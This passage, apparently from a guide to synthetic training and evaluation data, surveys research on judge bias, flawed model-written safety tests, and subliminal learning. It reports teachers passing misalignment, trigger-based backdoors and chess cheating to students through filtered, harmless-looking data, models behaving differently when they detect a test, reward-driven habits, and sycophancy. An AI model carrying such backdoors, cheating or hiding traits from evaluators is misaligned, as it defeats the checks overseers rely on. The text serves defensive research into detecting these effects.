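For two evenly matched students, a score of 23.6% means that each wins about 62% of the time when its own teacher is the judge and 38% when the other student's teacher is. The choice of judge would decide the winner. The near-zero scores in the last row show that using the same model as teacher and judge doesn't always cause a bias. Perhaps GPT-4o and Llama have similar preferences, so each rates the other's student about as highly as its own.

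Li and colleagues tested the other relationships on the GPT-4o and Gemini pair. To test inheritance, they trained a Mistral model on the judge's answers, then used it as the teacher for a new Mistral student. The score was still 19.3% with the same prompts and 22.3% with different ones, so passing the data through another model did not remove the bias. When the judges came from the same family as the teachers, the score fell to 8.9% for closely related models, such as GPT-4 Turbo judging GPT-4o's student, and 2.8% for more distant ones, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo.

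The bias also depends on how the student learns. It fell to 5.2% when the teachers only chose the better of two responses for preference training. It disappeared when the student saw a few of the teacher's answers in its prompt without being trained on them. Mixing in human-written data reduced the bias roughly in proportion, with no clear threshold at which it vanished. The bias was smallest on maths questions and larger on writing and programming questions.

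Preference leakage is hard to detect, partly because developers rarely disclose which models wrote their training data. The judges also don't seem to recognise their own students' answers. When asked to, they were right 30–53% of the time, no better than guessing. Yet a small classifier trained on the students' answers could identify which of the three wrote a given answer with 82% accuracy. The students' styles therefore differ, and judges can apparently respond to such differences without being able to identify them.

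Rewriting the answers to remove their style roughly halved the score for GPT-4o and Gemini, from 17.5% to 9.0%. The starting figure is lower than in the main experiment because this test used a newer Gemini judge. Rewriting did not help in a more realistic test, where people had already chosen the better of two answers, one of them from a model related to GPT-4, such as Alpaca. GPT-4 wrongly chose the related model's answer more often than it wrongly chose the other answer, by 17.8 percentage points. The difference was 18.7 points after the answers were paraphrased and 18.3 with a special prompt. Only a correction based on a separate set of examples reduced it substantially, to 7.3.

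The effect of preference leakage on public rankings is less certain. AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses GPT-4 as the judge, placed three Vicuna models related to GPT-4 an average of 1.33 places higher than LMArena did, which relies on human votes. Three models are too few to show that preference leakage caused the difference.

### Anthropic's model-written evaluations

In 2022, Anthropic published one of the best-known early tests partly written by a model, a set of about 24,500 multiple-choice questions on risky tendencies in AI systems, such as seeking power or wealth. People wrote about a third of the questions. An early internal version of Claude wrote most of the rest, and crowd workers checked some of its output.

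*Improving model written evals for AI safety benchmarking*, a 2024 critique, lists many faults. Some items had no question, and some questions appeared more than ten times. A few options contained hints such as "PICK THIS". The entire answer key was inverted in the power-seeking and wealth-seeking categories.

In the most striking result, Claude 3 Haiku gave the power-seeking answer to 25% of the human-written questions and 88% of the model-written ones. Inverting the answer key on two-option questions turns 12% into 88%, so an uncorrected key could explain much of that gap. It can't explain all the differences, because the two sets of questions gave significantly different results in at least 14 of the 16 categories.

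A model judge from another company rated the human-written questions lower than the model-written ones, with average quality scores of 7.2 and 8.1 out of 10. These scores are weak evidence about whether the answer keys are correct, since a judge can easily overlook an inverted key in a well-written question.

The critique also describes a useful check called limit testing. For a test of power-seeking, the builder tells a model to answer in the most power-seeking way possible, then in the least. The scores should be close to 100% and 0%. If they aren't, some of the questions are probably unclear or have the wrong answer key, or the model refuses to answer them.

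Anthropic has since released tools that generate whole conversations. Petri, released in October 2025, uses scenarios supplied by a researcher to start long exchanges between a model and simulated users and tools. *Petri 2.0* (2026) added measures to make the scenarios more realistic, because models may behave differently when they detect a test. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) introduced *Bloom*, a tool that generates many scenarios to measure how often a given behaviour occurs. They report that its results correlate strongly with hand-labelled judgements and that it can distinguish normal models from those deliberately made to misbehave.

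These conversations are closer to real use than a choice between A and B. But models still write the scenarios, so the comparison with human labels matters more than it did for a fixed list of questions, which anyone could read and correct.

### Choosing the author, the key and the grader

The simplest precaution is to use models from different families to write and grade the test, and to avoid testing either of them. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) recommends this split for checking whether hiring software discriminates. The method generates a neutral CV, then copies that each add one personal detail, such as age or gender. If the same model family writes and scores the CVs, a difference in scores may reflect its tendency to score its own style higher. The generator might also weaken the work history when it adds the detail.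 A different grader would not fix that, so someone has to read the pairs and check that nothing else changed.

Sometimes the models worth testing are also the best available for writing the questions. *ArabLegalEval* (2024), a test of Arabic law, had GPT-4 write questions from some documents and Claude 3 Opus write them from the others, and neither model answered its own questions. This removes the most direct advantage, but the two models take different tests, and one may be easier. Giving both halves to several unrelated models would show how much the difficulty differs. GPT-4 also filtered all the questions, so it still affected which of Claude's questions were kept.

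Using several models to write the tests is another option. Yuan and colleagues had seven models pool their topics, reword each other's questions and help correct each other's answer keys. The researchers then gave less weight to tests whose results disagreed with the combined result. This raised the average correlation with human-written benchmarks from 0.655 to 0.833. Combining models can't remove mistakes that most of them share, and leading models share many.

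If the budget allows human work on only one part of the test, that part should probably be the answer key, the largest source of bias that Yuan and colleagues found. Experts should answer each question before they see the generated key, because it is easy to approve a plausible wrong answer.

Comparing a generated test with a small set of real questions shows whether the test measures the right thing. *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx, 2025) makes this comparison for systems that search a collection of documents and have a language model answer from what they find. It uses about 100 human-written and 100 generated questions for each of four collections.

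Kendall's tau measures agreement between the two rankings. It is 1 when the order is identical and −1 when it is reversed. For four search settings, such as retrieving one passage or ten, average tau was 0.67 to 0.84 on several standard measures of answer quality. Four settings form six pairs, and tau is 0.67 when one pair is in the opposite order, so the rankings were nearly the same. But for five answering models, tau was often low and sometimes negative. One of the five was GPT-4o, which wrote the generated questions.

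The generated questions were also easier and usually more specific. One asked which award Ethan Peck won at a 2009 film festival, while a human-written question asked how many state parks there are in Virginia, without giving a year. A single passage was usually enough to answer a generated question, but often not enough to answer a human-written one. A company could reasonably use a test like this to tune its search settings, but not to choose a model.

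If a system scores 80% on a reference set of 200 questions, the margin of error is about 5.5 points either way. That is too wide to distinguish two models with similar scores, but narrow enough to detect a drop from 95% on generated questions to 80% on real ones.

### When generated tests are a poor choice

hamel.dev's *Are there scenarios where synthetic data may not be reliable?* (2025), part of the same collection of advice as Husain and Shankar's guide, lists five situations in which generated examples can mislead:

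- specialist documents such as legal filings and medical records, which have quirks that generators miss
- languages and dialects with little training data
- subjects where nobody can check whether the examples are realistic
- medicine, law and emergency response, where a missed edge case can do serious harm
- groups of users whom the generator is likely to misrepresent

Xu and colleagues found the clearest bias in languages with little training data. Builders are also least likely to have human-written tests in these languages, or people to check generated ones. A comparison between models of very different quality may still be safe. In Bemba, the same three leading models all ranked three weaker open models in the same order.

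Generated drafts can be used even for high-stakes tests if experts are available to correct them, as DisastQA shows. Without those experts, a hospital that wants to test an assistant for its nurses would do better to collect a few dozen real questions from nurses and have a clinician write the answers.

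## Traits that pass through data which reads as harmless

Audits, filters and counts can only catch a fault that shows somewhere in the data. But a student model can pick up a trait of its teacher from data in which every item is correct and unrelated to the trait. Someone could therefore read the whole dataset, find no errors, and still train a model that picks up a fault from it.

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) named this effect in *Subliminal Learning*. They instructed a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. A second model, trained only on those lists, became much more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal.

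### The number experiments

The experiment has five steps:

1. The researchers choose a base model, which is the model that both teacher and student start from.
2. They turn one copy into the teacher by giving it a trait, either through a system prompt (a standing instruction such as "You love owls") or through fine-tuning.
3. The teacher continues lists of numbers, such as 285, 574, 384.
4. A program discards every reply that doesn't match a strict number format, so no word about owls can remain.
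5. The researchers fine-tune a fresh copy of the base model on the remaining lists, without the owl prompt, and ask this student about its favourite animal in many different ways.

*Nature* published the study in April 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), students based on GPT-4.1 named their teacher's favourite animal or tree over 60% of the time, compared with 12% for a control student trained on the same kind of number lists from a teacher with no favourite. The control rules out the possibility that fine-tuning on just any list of numbers explains the result.

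Cloud and colleagues found the same effect with a more serious trait, misalignment, which is a tendency to act against the developers' intentions, for instance by giving harmful advice. They removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from a misaligned teacher's output, but the student trained on the rest still produced harmful answers. In another version, the teacher wrote out its reasoning on maths problems, and the researchers kept only correct solutions with harmless reasoning. The student trained on these solutions also became misaligned, while students of ordinary teachers did not.

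The researchers also tried to find the traits in the data in three ways, none of which worked reliably. They asked language models to classify the data, put examples of it into a model's prompt to see whether the model would show the trait, and read many examples themselves.

Changing the student's base model mostly stopped the transfer. Numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher affected a GPT-4.1 nano student but not a Qwen2.5 student. This is good evidence that the lists contain no general code for "owl", because a different model could presumably learn such a code too. The exception was GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which passed traits to each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint (a saved state of a partly trained model).

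### Why shared starting weights matter

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. Cloud and colleagues proved that if a teacher model and a student model start from the same weights, training the student for one small enough step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student's weights towards the teacher's.

In a simplified version of the argument, the teacher's weights differ from the starting weights by a small change Δ. Its output on a given input then differs from the starting model's by about JΔ, where J is the matrix of how strongly each output responds to each weight. A student that begins at the starting weights and is trained to reduce the squared difference between its output and the teacher's takes a step proportional to JᵀJΔ. The overlap between that step and the teacher's change is Δ·JᵀJΔ, which equals |JΔ|². This can't be negative, so the step never points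 away from the teacher, whatever the input is about.

A toy model has two weights, *a* and *b*, which both start at 0. Its answer to a number prompt is *a* + *b*, and its liking for owls is *a*. The teacher has *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, so it answers 1. A student trained to answer 1 raises both weights equally, because both affect the answer equally, and stops when each is 0.5. It now has half of the teacher's liking for owls, although it was trained only on the number 1. In a different base model, the liking for owls might be *a* − *b*, and the same training would leave it at 0.

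No filter would flag the number 1. The theorem covers only one small training step, and real training takes many. It also doesn't predict which behaviours will change noticeably. Cloud and colleagues found the effect in a very different setting, a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The student network learned to recognise digits without training on any images of them or on the teacher's digit scores.

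### Faithful paraphrases

Few people train chatbots on lists of numbers, but many train them on rephrased text, which made up most of the synthetic data for Arcee's Trinity models. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) tested whether a paraphrase can carry a trait when its meaning is fixed.

Researchers instructed a teacher model, GPT-4.1 nano, to love a particular animal and then had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences faithfully. Some of the sentences had nothing to do with animals, while others attacked the teacher's favourite, for example by calling dolphins vicious bullies. Another model scored each paraphrase from 0 to 1 for how well it preserved the meaning, and the researchers kept only those scoring above 0.95. Each student model trained on 10,000 paraphrases. The table shows how much more often each student named the animal than did a student whose teacher had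 no favourite.

| Teacher's favourite | Unrelated sentences | Sentences attacking the animal |
|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | +19.1 points | +18.1 points |
| Eagle | +11.1 points | +12.8 points |
| Owl | +3.6 points (could be chance) | not tested |
| Elephant | +2.6 points | not tested |
| Wolf | +2.1 points | not tested |

Training a student model on thousands of insults to dolphins increased its preference for dolphins when a teacher model with that preference had paraphrased the insults. The mentions of dolphins alone don't explain the increase, because the same insults had no significant effect when a neutral teacher paraphrased them.

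A possible objection is that the teacher softened the insults. Gisler and colleagues had a second model recheck 4,000 paraphrases for each animal and type of sentence, then read only the ones it rejected. They found seven softened or reversed insults to dolphins, about 0.3% of the accepted paraphrases. Both models could still have missed slight softening in the paraphrases nobody read. The effect was also strong for only two of the five animals.

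### What the student learns

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that a prompt such as "You love cats" acts much like a steering vector. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to a model's activations, the values it computes while processing text, to change its behaviour in a particular way. They also found that the student learns a similar vector from the numbers the teacher generates.

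Two interventions support this account. Removing the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers almost completely prevented the trait from transferring. Undoing the corresponding change in a trained student removed more than half of the acquired behaviour, so the rest must have some other source.

The account also explains why some traits don't transfer. In a test of 16 animals, adding the vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs to the base model didn't make it prefer them, and students didn't acquire those preferences either. The account also fits the finding that traits fail to transfer between different base models, because the side effects of the "cat" vector on which numbers a model writes differ from one model to the next.

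Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu et al., 2026) attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. The add-on's size depends on a setting called rank. In one Qwen model, the preference for wolves was 8.9% before training. After training, it was 1.0% at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. The effect disappeared with full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights. It also mostly disappeared when the system prompt in the test differed from the one in training. At rank 32, the preference fell from 50.4% to 12.9% when the test used an empty system prompt.

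Blank and colleagues also failed to produce the effect with full fine-tuning. But *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports that a strengthened version, which uses a trained steering vector in the teacher, does transfer under full fine-tuning. Calling the effect an artifact therefore seems too strong. Its fragility also offers builders little reassurance, since a trait that depends on the prompt can stay hidden in testing and appear once the model is in use.

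### Tracing the trait back to training items

Data attribution could in principle find the items responsible for a trait even if nobody can see the trait in the data, because it doesn't rely on what the items mean. It estimates how much each training item pushed a model towards a given behaviour. Roughly, it compares the change in weights that an item causes with the change that would make the behaviour more likely.

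In September 2026, Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues tested this in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* on three small open models, with three favourite animals for each. They ranked the training data with three attribution methods, removed different shares of it, and trained new students on the rest. They either removed whole lists of numbers or ignored single tokens within a list during training.

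The best method, EK-FAC, worked well in some cases. For a Qwen model and a preference for dogs, training on only the top-ranked 10% of tokens had the same effect as training on all of them. For elephants, the ranking separated harmful from harmless tokens much less clearly. Removing whole lists was less effective with every method, and for three of the nine combinations of model and animal, EK-FAC's ranking of whole lists was statistically no better than chance. The researchers found no consistent explanation for why EK-FAC worked in some cases and not others.

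The strongest signal came from divergence tokens, the few places in a list where teachers with different favourites would write different numbers. Finding them requires several comparison teachers with other traits, which someone with only the dataset doesn't have. Attribution has a similar drawback. It needs examples of the behaviour it traces, so a builder who doesn't suspect a preference for elephants will not look for the items that caused it.

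### From favourite animals to serious faults

A favourite animal is a very simple trait, which a one-line prompt can produce. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, tested more complicated ones:

- **A skill.** They trained a Qwen model to count letters in a list of words, then had it answer unrelated requests. A student trained on those answers counted correctly 59.8% of the time, up from 27.3%. The teacher managed 95.2%.
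- **A backdoor**, which is a behaviour that appears only after a trigger. The teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Students trained on its numbers did so 23.5% of the time, and never after a man's name.
- **Cheating.** In a chess game that a model can win only by cheating, for example by overwriting the position of the pieces, students of a cheating teacher tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the base model.

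The chess students, and most of the backdoor students, were trained on the text and on the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely next tokens at each step. These probabilities reveal far more about the teacher than the chosen token alone. Someone who downloads a dataset normally gets only the text. With text alone, transferring the backdoor took 4.5 million lists instead of 90,000, and the French replies peaked at 17.0%. The letter-counting skill also transferred through text alone, but not to a student with a different base model.

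Dubiński and colleagues call their results an existence proof and say they have not shown how much the effect matters in commercial training. König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) also found transfer in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*. They pushed teachers towards undesirable behaviour, trained students on harmless data from them, and measured transfer ratios of up to 0.61. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), the student wrote the text and a misaligned teacher only scored it. The student still became misaligned, and filtering out 15–20% of the samples made no difference.

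These experiments show that bad behaviour can pass through data that looks harmless. They don't show that this happens often in practice, or that complex faults such as long-term scheming would be passed on in this way. In most of the experiments, the researchers deliberately gave the teacher a strong trait and trained the student only on that teacher's output, whereas developers usually mix data from many sources.

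Mixing a dataset with other data doesn't reliably protect a model. *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that a dataset's effect can depend on the other data in the mix, so auditing one dataset alone has limits. An Anthropic stress test in October 2026 showed that data that passes safety screening can still make a model misaligned.

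### Recording provenance

Since the items may not reveal the trait, the builder needs to know which model wrote them and under what instructions. The *Nature* paper concludes that safety evaluations may have to examine the origins of models and training data as well as behaviour. A provenance record for a small dataset can fit on one page, as in this invented example:

| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
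| Dataset and version | Support questions, version 3 |
| Generator | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, downloaded 3 March 2026 |
| Generator's base model | Qwen2.5-7B ("unknown" if the developer doesn't disclose it) |
| Changes to the generator | None (otherwise the fine-tuning data or steering used) |
| Prompts | Full text of the system prompt and all templates |
| Settings | Temperature 1.0, random seed 42 |
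| Seeds and sources | 150 questions written by staff |
| Parser, filters and judges | Version of each, with the number of items it removed |
| Tests of the generator | Traits tested, date and results |
| Audit | 200 random items, 9 wrong (4.5%, interval 2.4% to 8.3%) |
| Used in | Students trained on it, their base models and the rest of the mix |

Each dataset item then needs only an identifier pointing to its record. If someone later finds a fault in the generator, the last row shows which students to retest.

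The record should include the system prompt word for word. In the owl experiment, the teacher differed from its control only in a few sentences of its prompt, and a reader could not see their effect in the output.

The record should also include any filters applied to the data, because selection alone can introduce a trait. In a preliminary note, *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) report that they shifted models' favourite animals without a teacher model, by choosing which random numbers the models were trained on.

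### Testing the generator

A trait that can't be seen in the numbers a teacher model generates may be obvious in conversation with it. Asking the teacher with a preference for owls to name its favourite animal would have revealed the trait immediately. Gisler and colleagues therefore suggest testing the generator directly. The test should use the same version and system prompt as the generation run, because testing the model without that prompt would miss anything the prompt adds.

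Direct testing can miss a trait if the tester doesn't think of the right questions, or if the model behaves well only when it detects a test. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) proposes instead questioning a student model trained on the generator's outputs. The idea is that, with a suitable training set-up, the student will pick up a hidden behaviour faster than the tendency to hide it.

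Another approach, from Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, is to search for the system prompt that would have made the base model most likely to write a given dataset. On number lists from teachers that loved a particular animal, the recovered prompt named that animal in 18 of 20 runs. It did so even for some datasets that failed to pass the trait to a student. The search was less reliable when a steering vector had given the teacher its trait. It also needs full access to the model's weights, so it can't be used with a generator that is available only through a company's website.

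### Choosing a different base model

The simplest defence is to use a generator from another model family, which takes little extra effort when a suitable one exists. A developer who wants a model to learn from its own output can't use this defence.

Models with different names can share an origin, as GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o do, and developers don't always disclose what they built a model from. There is also some evidence that traits can pass between unrelated models. Gisler and colleagues cite a study by Draganov and colleagues that found such transfer through answers to ordinary requests, although hints of the trait remained in the text after filtering. Using a different base model also doesn't protect against ordinary biases, which any student model can learn from the content of the text.

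A builder can also use data from several generators. *Defense via Consensus* (2026) treats independently sourced datasets as backups for one another, so that a trait found in only a few of them has less influence on the model's final output. This fails if most of the sources share the trait.

### Testing the student

The student needs its own tests even if the generator passed. The most informative comparison is with a control student, trained the same way on answers that an unmodified copy of the generator gave to the same prompts. Any difference then comes from the modification and not from fine-tuning in general. If the generator was never modified, the next best comparison is with the base model, though fine-tuning itself may cause some of the difference.

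The tests should include the system prompts used in training and those planned for deployment, since the wolf preference nearly disappeared when the prompt changed. They should also cover more than the teacher's known traits, because *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a student can pick up a related trait instead.

Some newer methods look for traits that nobody has thought to test for. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, train copies of the base model on several different datasets from one teacher and compare how the weights change. Skills such as coding should affect some copies more than others, while a trait of the teacher should affect all of them about equally. They then isolate the most consistent change and exaggerate it until the model brings up the trait unprompted. They call this a screening procedure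 because it always finds some consistent change, which may not be a trait. So far, they have tested it only on animal preferences. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) also describes a way to read traits from a student's weight changes, without the training data.

### Forecasting a dataset's effect

Testing a student means training it first, which is expensive if the data turns out to be bad. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how well language models can predict the damage before training. Its benchmark has over 5,000 questions, each asking whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset would clearly increase a specific fault, such as deception or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

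When asked directly for a forecast, leading models did about as well as guessing, which would score 50%. GPT-5.6 Sol was right 48.8% of the time and Claude Fable 5 51.0%. The best forecaster scored 69.7%. It uses one language model to read the dataset and another to rate how strongly and broadly the data pushes a model towards misbehaviour. A simple statistical formula then combines those ratings with how often the fault usually appears after fine-tuning and how often the model showed it beforehand.

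Another measure is the chance that a forecaster gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen harmful case than to a harmless one. The best forecaster scored 0.801, and the directly prompted models scored 0.48 to 0.65. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 0.785 when given the same ratings and rates, so most of the improvement came from that information. The formula mainly made the probabilities more accurate.

A forecaster with about 70% accuracy can produce more false alarms than correct ones, because most fine-tuning does not cause a given fault. In the benchmark's test questions, the fault appeared in about 22% of cases. If a forecaster caught 70% of those and correctly cleared 70% of the rest, it would flag about 39 of every 100 cases, and only about 15 of those would have the fault. That may be good enough for deciding which datasets to examine first, but not for rejecting them automatically.

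The results cover only supervised fine-tuning on 1,000 examples at a time, and the benchmark measures faults with multiple-choice questions. When Chen and colleagues used the forecasts to remove suspicious items from a real dataset, students usually did better on those questions, but the benefit in open-ended conversations was unclear. The forecaster also depends on a model reading the data, so it can help when a dataset has visible flaws but its effects are hard to judge. It would probably find nothing suspicious in a list of numbers generated by a model that loves owls.

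## Investigating a fault or optimising a score

Suppose a student model trained on 50,000 generated answers does worse than its builder expected. The builder can investigate by finding the cause of the faults, removing it and checking that the faults go away. Or the builder can optimise by trying new prompts, filters and data mixes and keeping whatever raises a proxy score. Optimising is tempting because a program can do it overnight and nobody has to understand why a change worked.

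### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives an example with a model that can write only three outputs, called A, B and C here. The proxy score is 60% true quality and 40% an irrelevant feature that raters happened to reward, such as a confident tone.

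| Output | How often the model writes it | True quality | Irrelevant feature | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

The average quality is 0.743. The proxy's correlation with true quality is about 0.88, because C is too rare to lower it much. A builder who compared the proxy with expert ratings on an ordinary sample would probably approve it. But C has the highest proxy score, so a model trained hard enough to maximise that score will write C almost every time, and the average quality will fall to 0.4.

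The problem is easy to miss because quality doesn't fall straight away. Suppose the builder has the model write several candidates for each prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

| Candidates per prompt | Average proxy score of those kept | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 4 | 0.613 | 0.844 |
| 10 | 0.624 | 0.808 |
| 50 | 0.633 | 0.582 |
| 200 | 0.640 | 0.409 |

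Choosing the best of four candidates improves the data, but choosing the best of 50 makes it worse than not choosing at all. The proxy score rises in every row, so a builder who watches only that score would see no reason to stop. Someone who read the kept outputs would be more likely to notice the problem, since C already makes up 18% of them at ten candidates.

Optimising a score is not a mistake in itself. Gans also proves that if the proxy equals true quality, training towards it never makes the outputs worse on average. Problems arise when outputs that are rare at first score well for the wrong reason.

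### OpenAI's goblins

From late 2025, ChatGPT increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in its metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how staff traced the habit to its source. A single "little goblin" does not harm an answer, and staff had no drop in test scores to alert them.

In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, OpenAI first measured how often the model used the words "goblin" and "gremlin". Staff were checking it for verbal tics because users had complained that it was overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had come across a few mentions of goblins asked them to include these in the check. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%. Neither increase seemed alarming at the time.

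A few months later, GPT-5.4 mentioned creatures much more often, and staff looked at where the mentions appeared. At the time, ChatGPT offered a choice of personalities, including one called "Nerdy", whose system prompt asked for playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", so mentions were about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in the rest. If the model had picked up a trend from the internet, the mentions would have been spread more evenly across personalities.

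The system prompt explained some of this, but not why the habit got worse with successive models. Staff suspected the reinforcement learning, in which a model writes responses, a reward scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely. They used Codex, the company's coding agent, to compare training responses that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same task that didn't. This ruled out the possibility that the words appeared only because some tasks were about goblins. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style stood out because it tended to score the responses with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets examined.

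That reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet a third of the goblin mentions appeared without it. Staff tracked mentions during training and found that the rate without the prompt had risen by nearly the same proportion as the rate with it. OpenAI explains this as a loop. The reward favours playful responses, some of which mention goblins, so the model mentions goblins more often. Some of its responses then become SFT data, which strengthens the habit. A search of the SFT data for GPT-5.5 found many mentions of goblins and gremlins and suspicious numbers of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

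The paired comparison shows directly that the reward favoured creature words. The evidence that the habit spread from Nerdy training is weaker. The parallel rise fits that explanation, but it doesn't show how much of the spread came from SFT data and how much from reinforcement learning alone. Retraining one model without the reward and another without the affected SFT items would have separated the two effects, but it would have been expensive for such a minor fault.

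OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before anyone knew the cause. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, but it mentioned creatures even more often than GPT-5.4. For Codex, staff added an instruction to the prompt to suppress mentions of goblins. The instruction hides the habit without changing the model, and users can delete it to restore the original behaviour.

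Staff could instead have counted mentions of goblins and gremlins, treated the count as a score, and filtered the data until it fell. The score would have improved quickly, but the mentions of raccoons and pigeons would have stayed, and the reward would have kept producing more of them.

### Goodfire's data debugging

The goblin investigation started after users had encountered the fault. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, tried to find such faults in preference data before training on it. Goodfire, the company behind the research, sells the technique as part of a product called Silico, and its announcement, *Predictive Data Debugging*, is more optimistic than the paper.

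Their main test case was Dolci, an open dataset of about 260,000 preference pairs used to train the OLMo models. The method relies on a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's activations into separate features, many of which correspond to a recognisable concept such as refusing a request. For faults that run through the whole dataset, it works like this:

1. Run both responses in every pair through the model and record which features are active.
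2. Group features that tend to be active together into concepts, and group the pairs by topic, ignoring which response was preferred.
3. For each topic, calculate how much more often a concept appears in the preferred responses than in the rejected ones, then subtract the same figure for the rest of the dataset. Without the subtraction, a concept could stand out merely because preferred responses are longer.
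4. Discard results that change direction between two halves of the data, rank the rest, and read examples from the top of the list.

A second version starts from the prompts and looks for concepts that training would encourage only for one kind of request.

The researchers then trained a Llama model on Dolci and compared the changes in its behaviour with their predictions. The predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in how much each concept changed (R² of 0.9) for concepts found across the dataset, but only 58% for concepts tied to one kind of prompt. The announcement gives only the first figure. In both cases the prompts came from Dolci, so the figures measure how well the method predicts behaviour on prompts like those in the training data.

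The groups tied to one kind of prompt are harder to predict partly because they are tiny, often about 0.1% of the data. A group that size has about 260 pairs, and a random sample of 100 pairs would have a 10% chance of including any of them. The method also found faults in these groups that nobody had a test for. One group had prompts for fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond and pass gas, and the smell kills the fish. The preferred response was a vividly detailed scene, while the rejected one was a polite refusal. After training, the model complied enthusiastically with such requests.

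Training on another group made the model flatter people who asked nonsensical but profound-sounding questions about physics. The researchers had expected flattery to increase overall, but their general tests showed almost no change. In a third group, the preferred responses to sensitive questions contained more links. The trained model also added more links, and nearly all of them were invented.

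Training on Dolci made models more willing to help with harmful requests. Standard tests can detect this fault but don't show its cause. The method also traced it to the preference pairs that caused it. Many of these pairs presented the request as fiction, and the preferred response complied.

Bhalla and colleagues tested their repairs on faults they had planted. They altered the data for 5% of the prompts in each of two training stages so that the good responses mentioned goblins, and the trained model then mentioned goblins in half of its answers to benchmark questions. All four repairs, including deleting the goblin words and subtracting a goblin penalty from the reward, reduced this substantially. According to Goodfire, the method also identified the planted fault. But in the paper's experiment the researchers knew which fault to look for and built a detector from examples of it, so the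 result is better evidence that the repairs work than that the method can find an unknown fault.

Real faults were harder to repair. Adjusting the reward restored refusals of harmful requests fairly well and kept much of the accuracy that training had added. The researchers also reported the best repair they found for each of four of the faults tied to particular prompts. All four became less common on average, but only the drop in invented links was statistically reliable, and the model still invented more links than it had before preference training.

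Finding bad items doesn't always reveal the cause of a fault, as the fan fiction shows. The researchers removed the offending pairs from the preference data, but the model still learned the habit. They found a much larger group of the same kind of story in the SFT data, from an earlier stage of training. They suspect that related preference pairs strengthened a tendency the model already had.

### Generating data by influence score

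Builders who investigate usually change the prompt, generate new data, train a model, look at the result and guess what to change next. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *OPTIMSYN* that this is slow and unreliable because builders can't tell from the final score which change in wording caused it. They also found that generated items can closely resemble real ones in meaning and still have very different effects on a student model. A reader may therefore approve an item that teaches the student nothing useful.

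Their alternative uses data attribution to give each item an influence score, which is high if training on the item would change the student model in much the same direction as training on a set of real exam questions. One model writes five rubrics, or sets of instructions, for each source document. A larger model follows each rubric to write a question and answer, and that item's influence score is the reward for the rubric writer. After training, the rubrics used fewer vague words such as "focus" and more specific ones such as "completeness" and "logical soundness".

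The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on the resulting data, and it improved on all 12 of the medicine and humanities benchmarks they tested. Its accuracy on history questions from MMLU-Pro rose from 22.8% to 57.0%, though training on any of four other datasets raised it to about 50% or slightly more. The model came first on four benchmarks and tied for first on one when compared with models trained on those four and other existing datasets.

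That is a good result for a method that needs little expert knowledge, but influence is still a proxy for the student's accuracy. It accounted for 57% of the variation in accuracy among random subsets of 2,000 items and 54% among random subsets of 4,000. The relationship also flattened among the subsets with the highest influence, the kind that optimisation produces. For the medical data, influence was calculated using the official test questions of MedQA, which is also one of the 12 benchmarks, so the MedQA score is not a fair test.

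### Automated researchers

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had Claude agents run the whole loop. The agents worked on ten faults in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training). Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour, received a score, and tried again.

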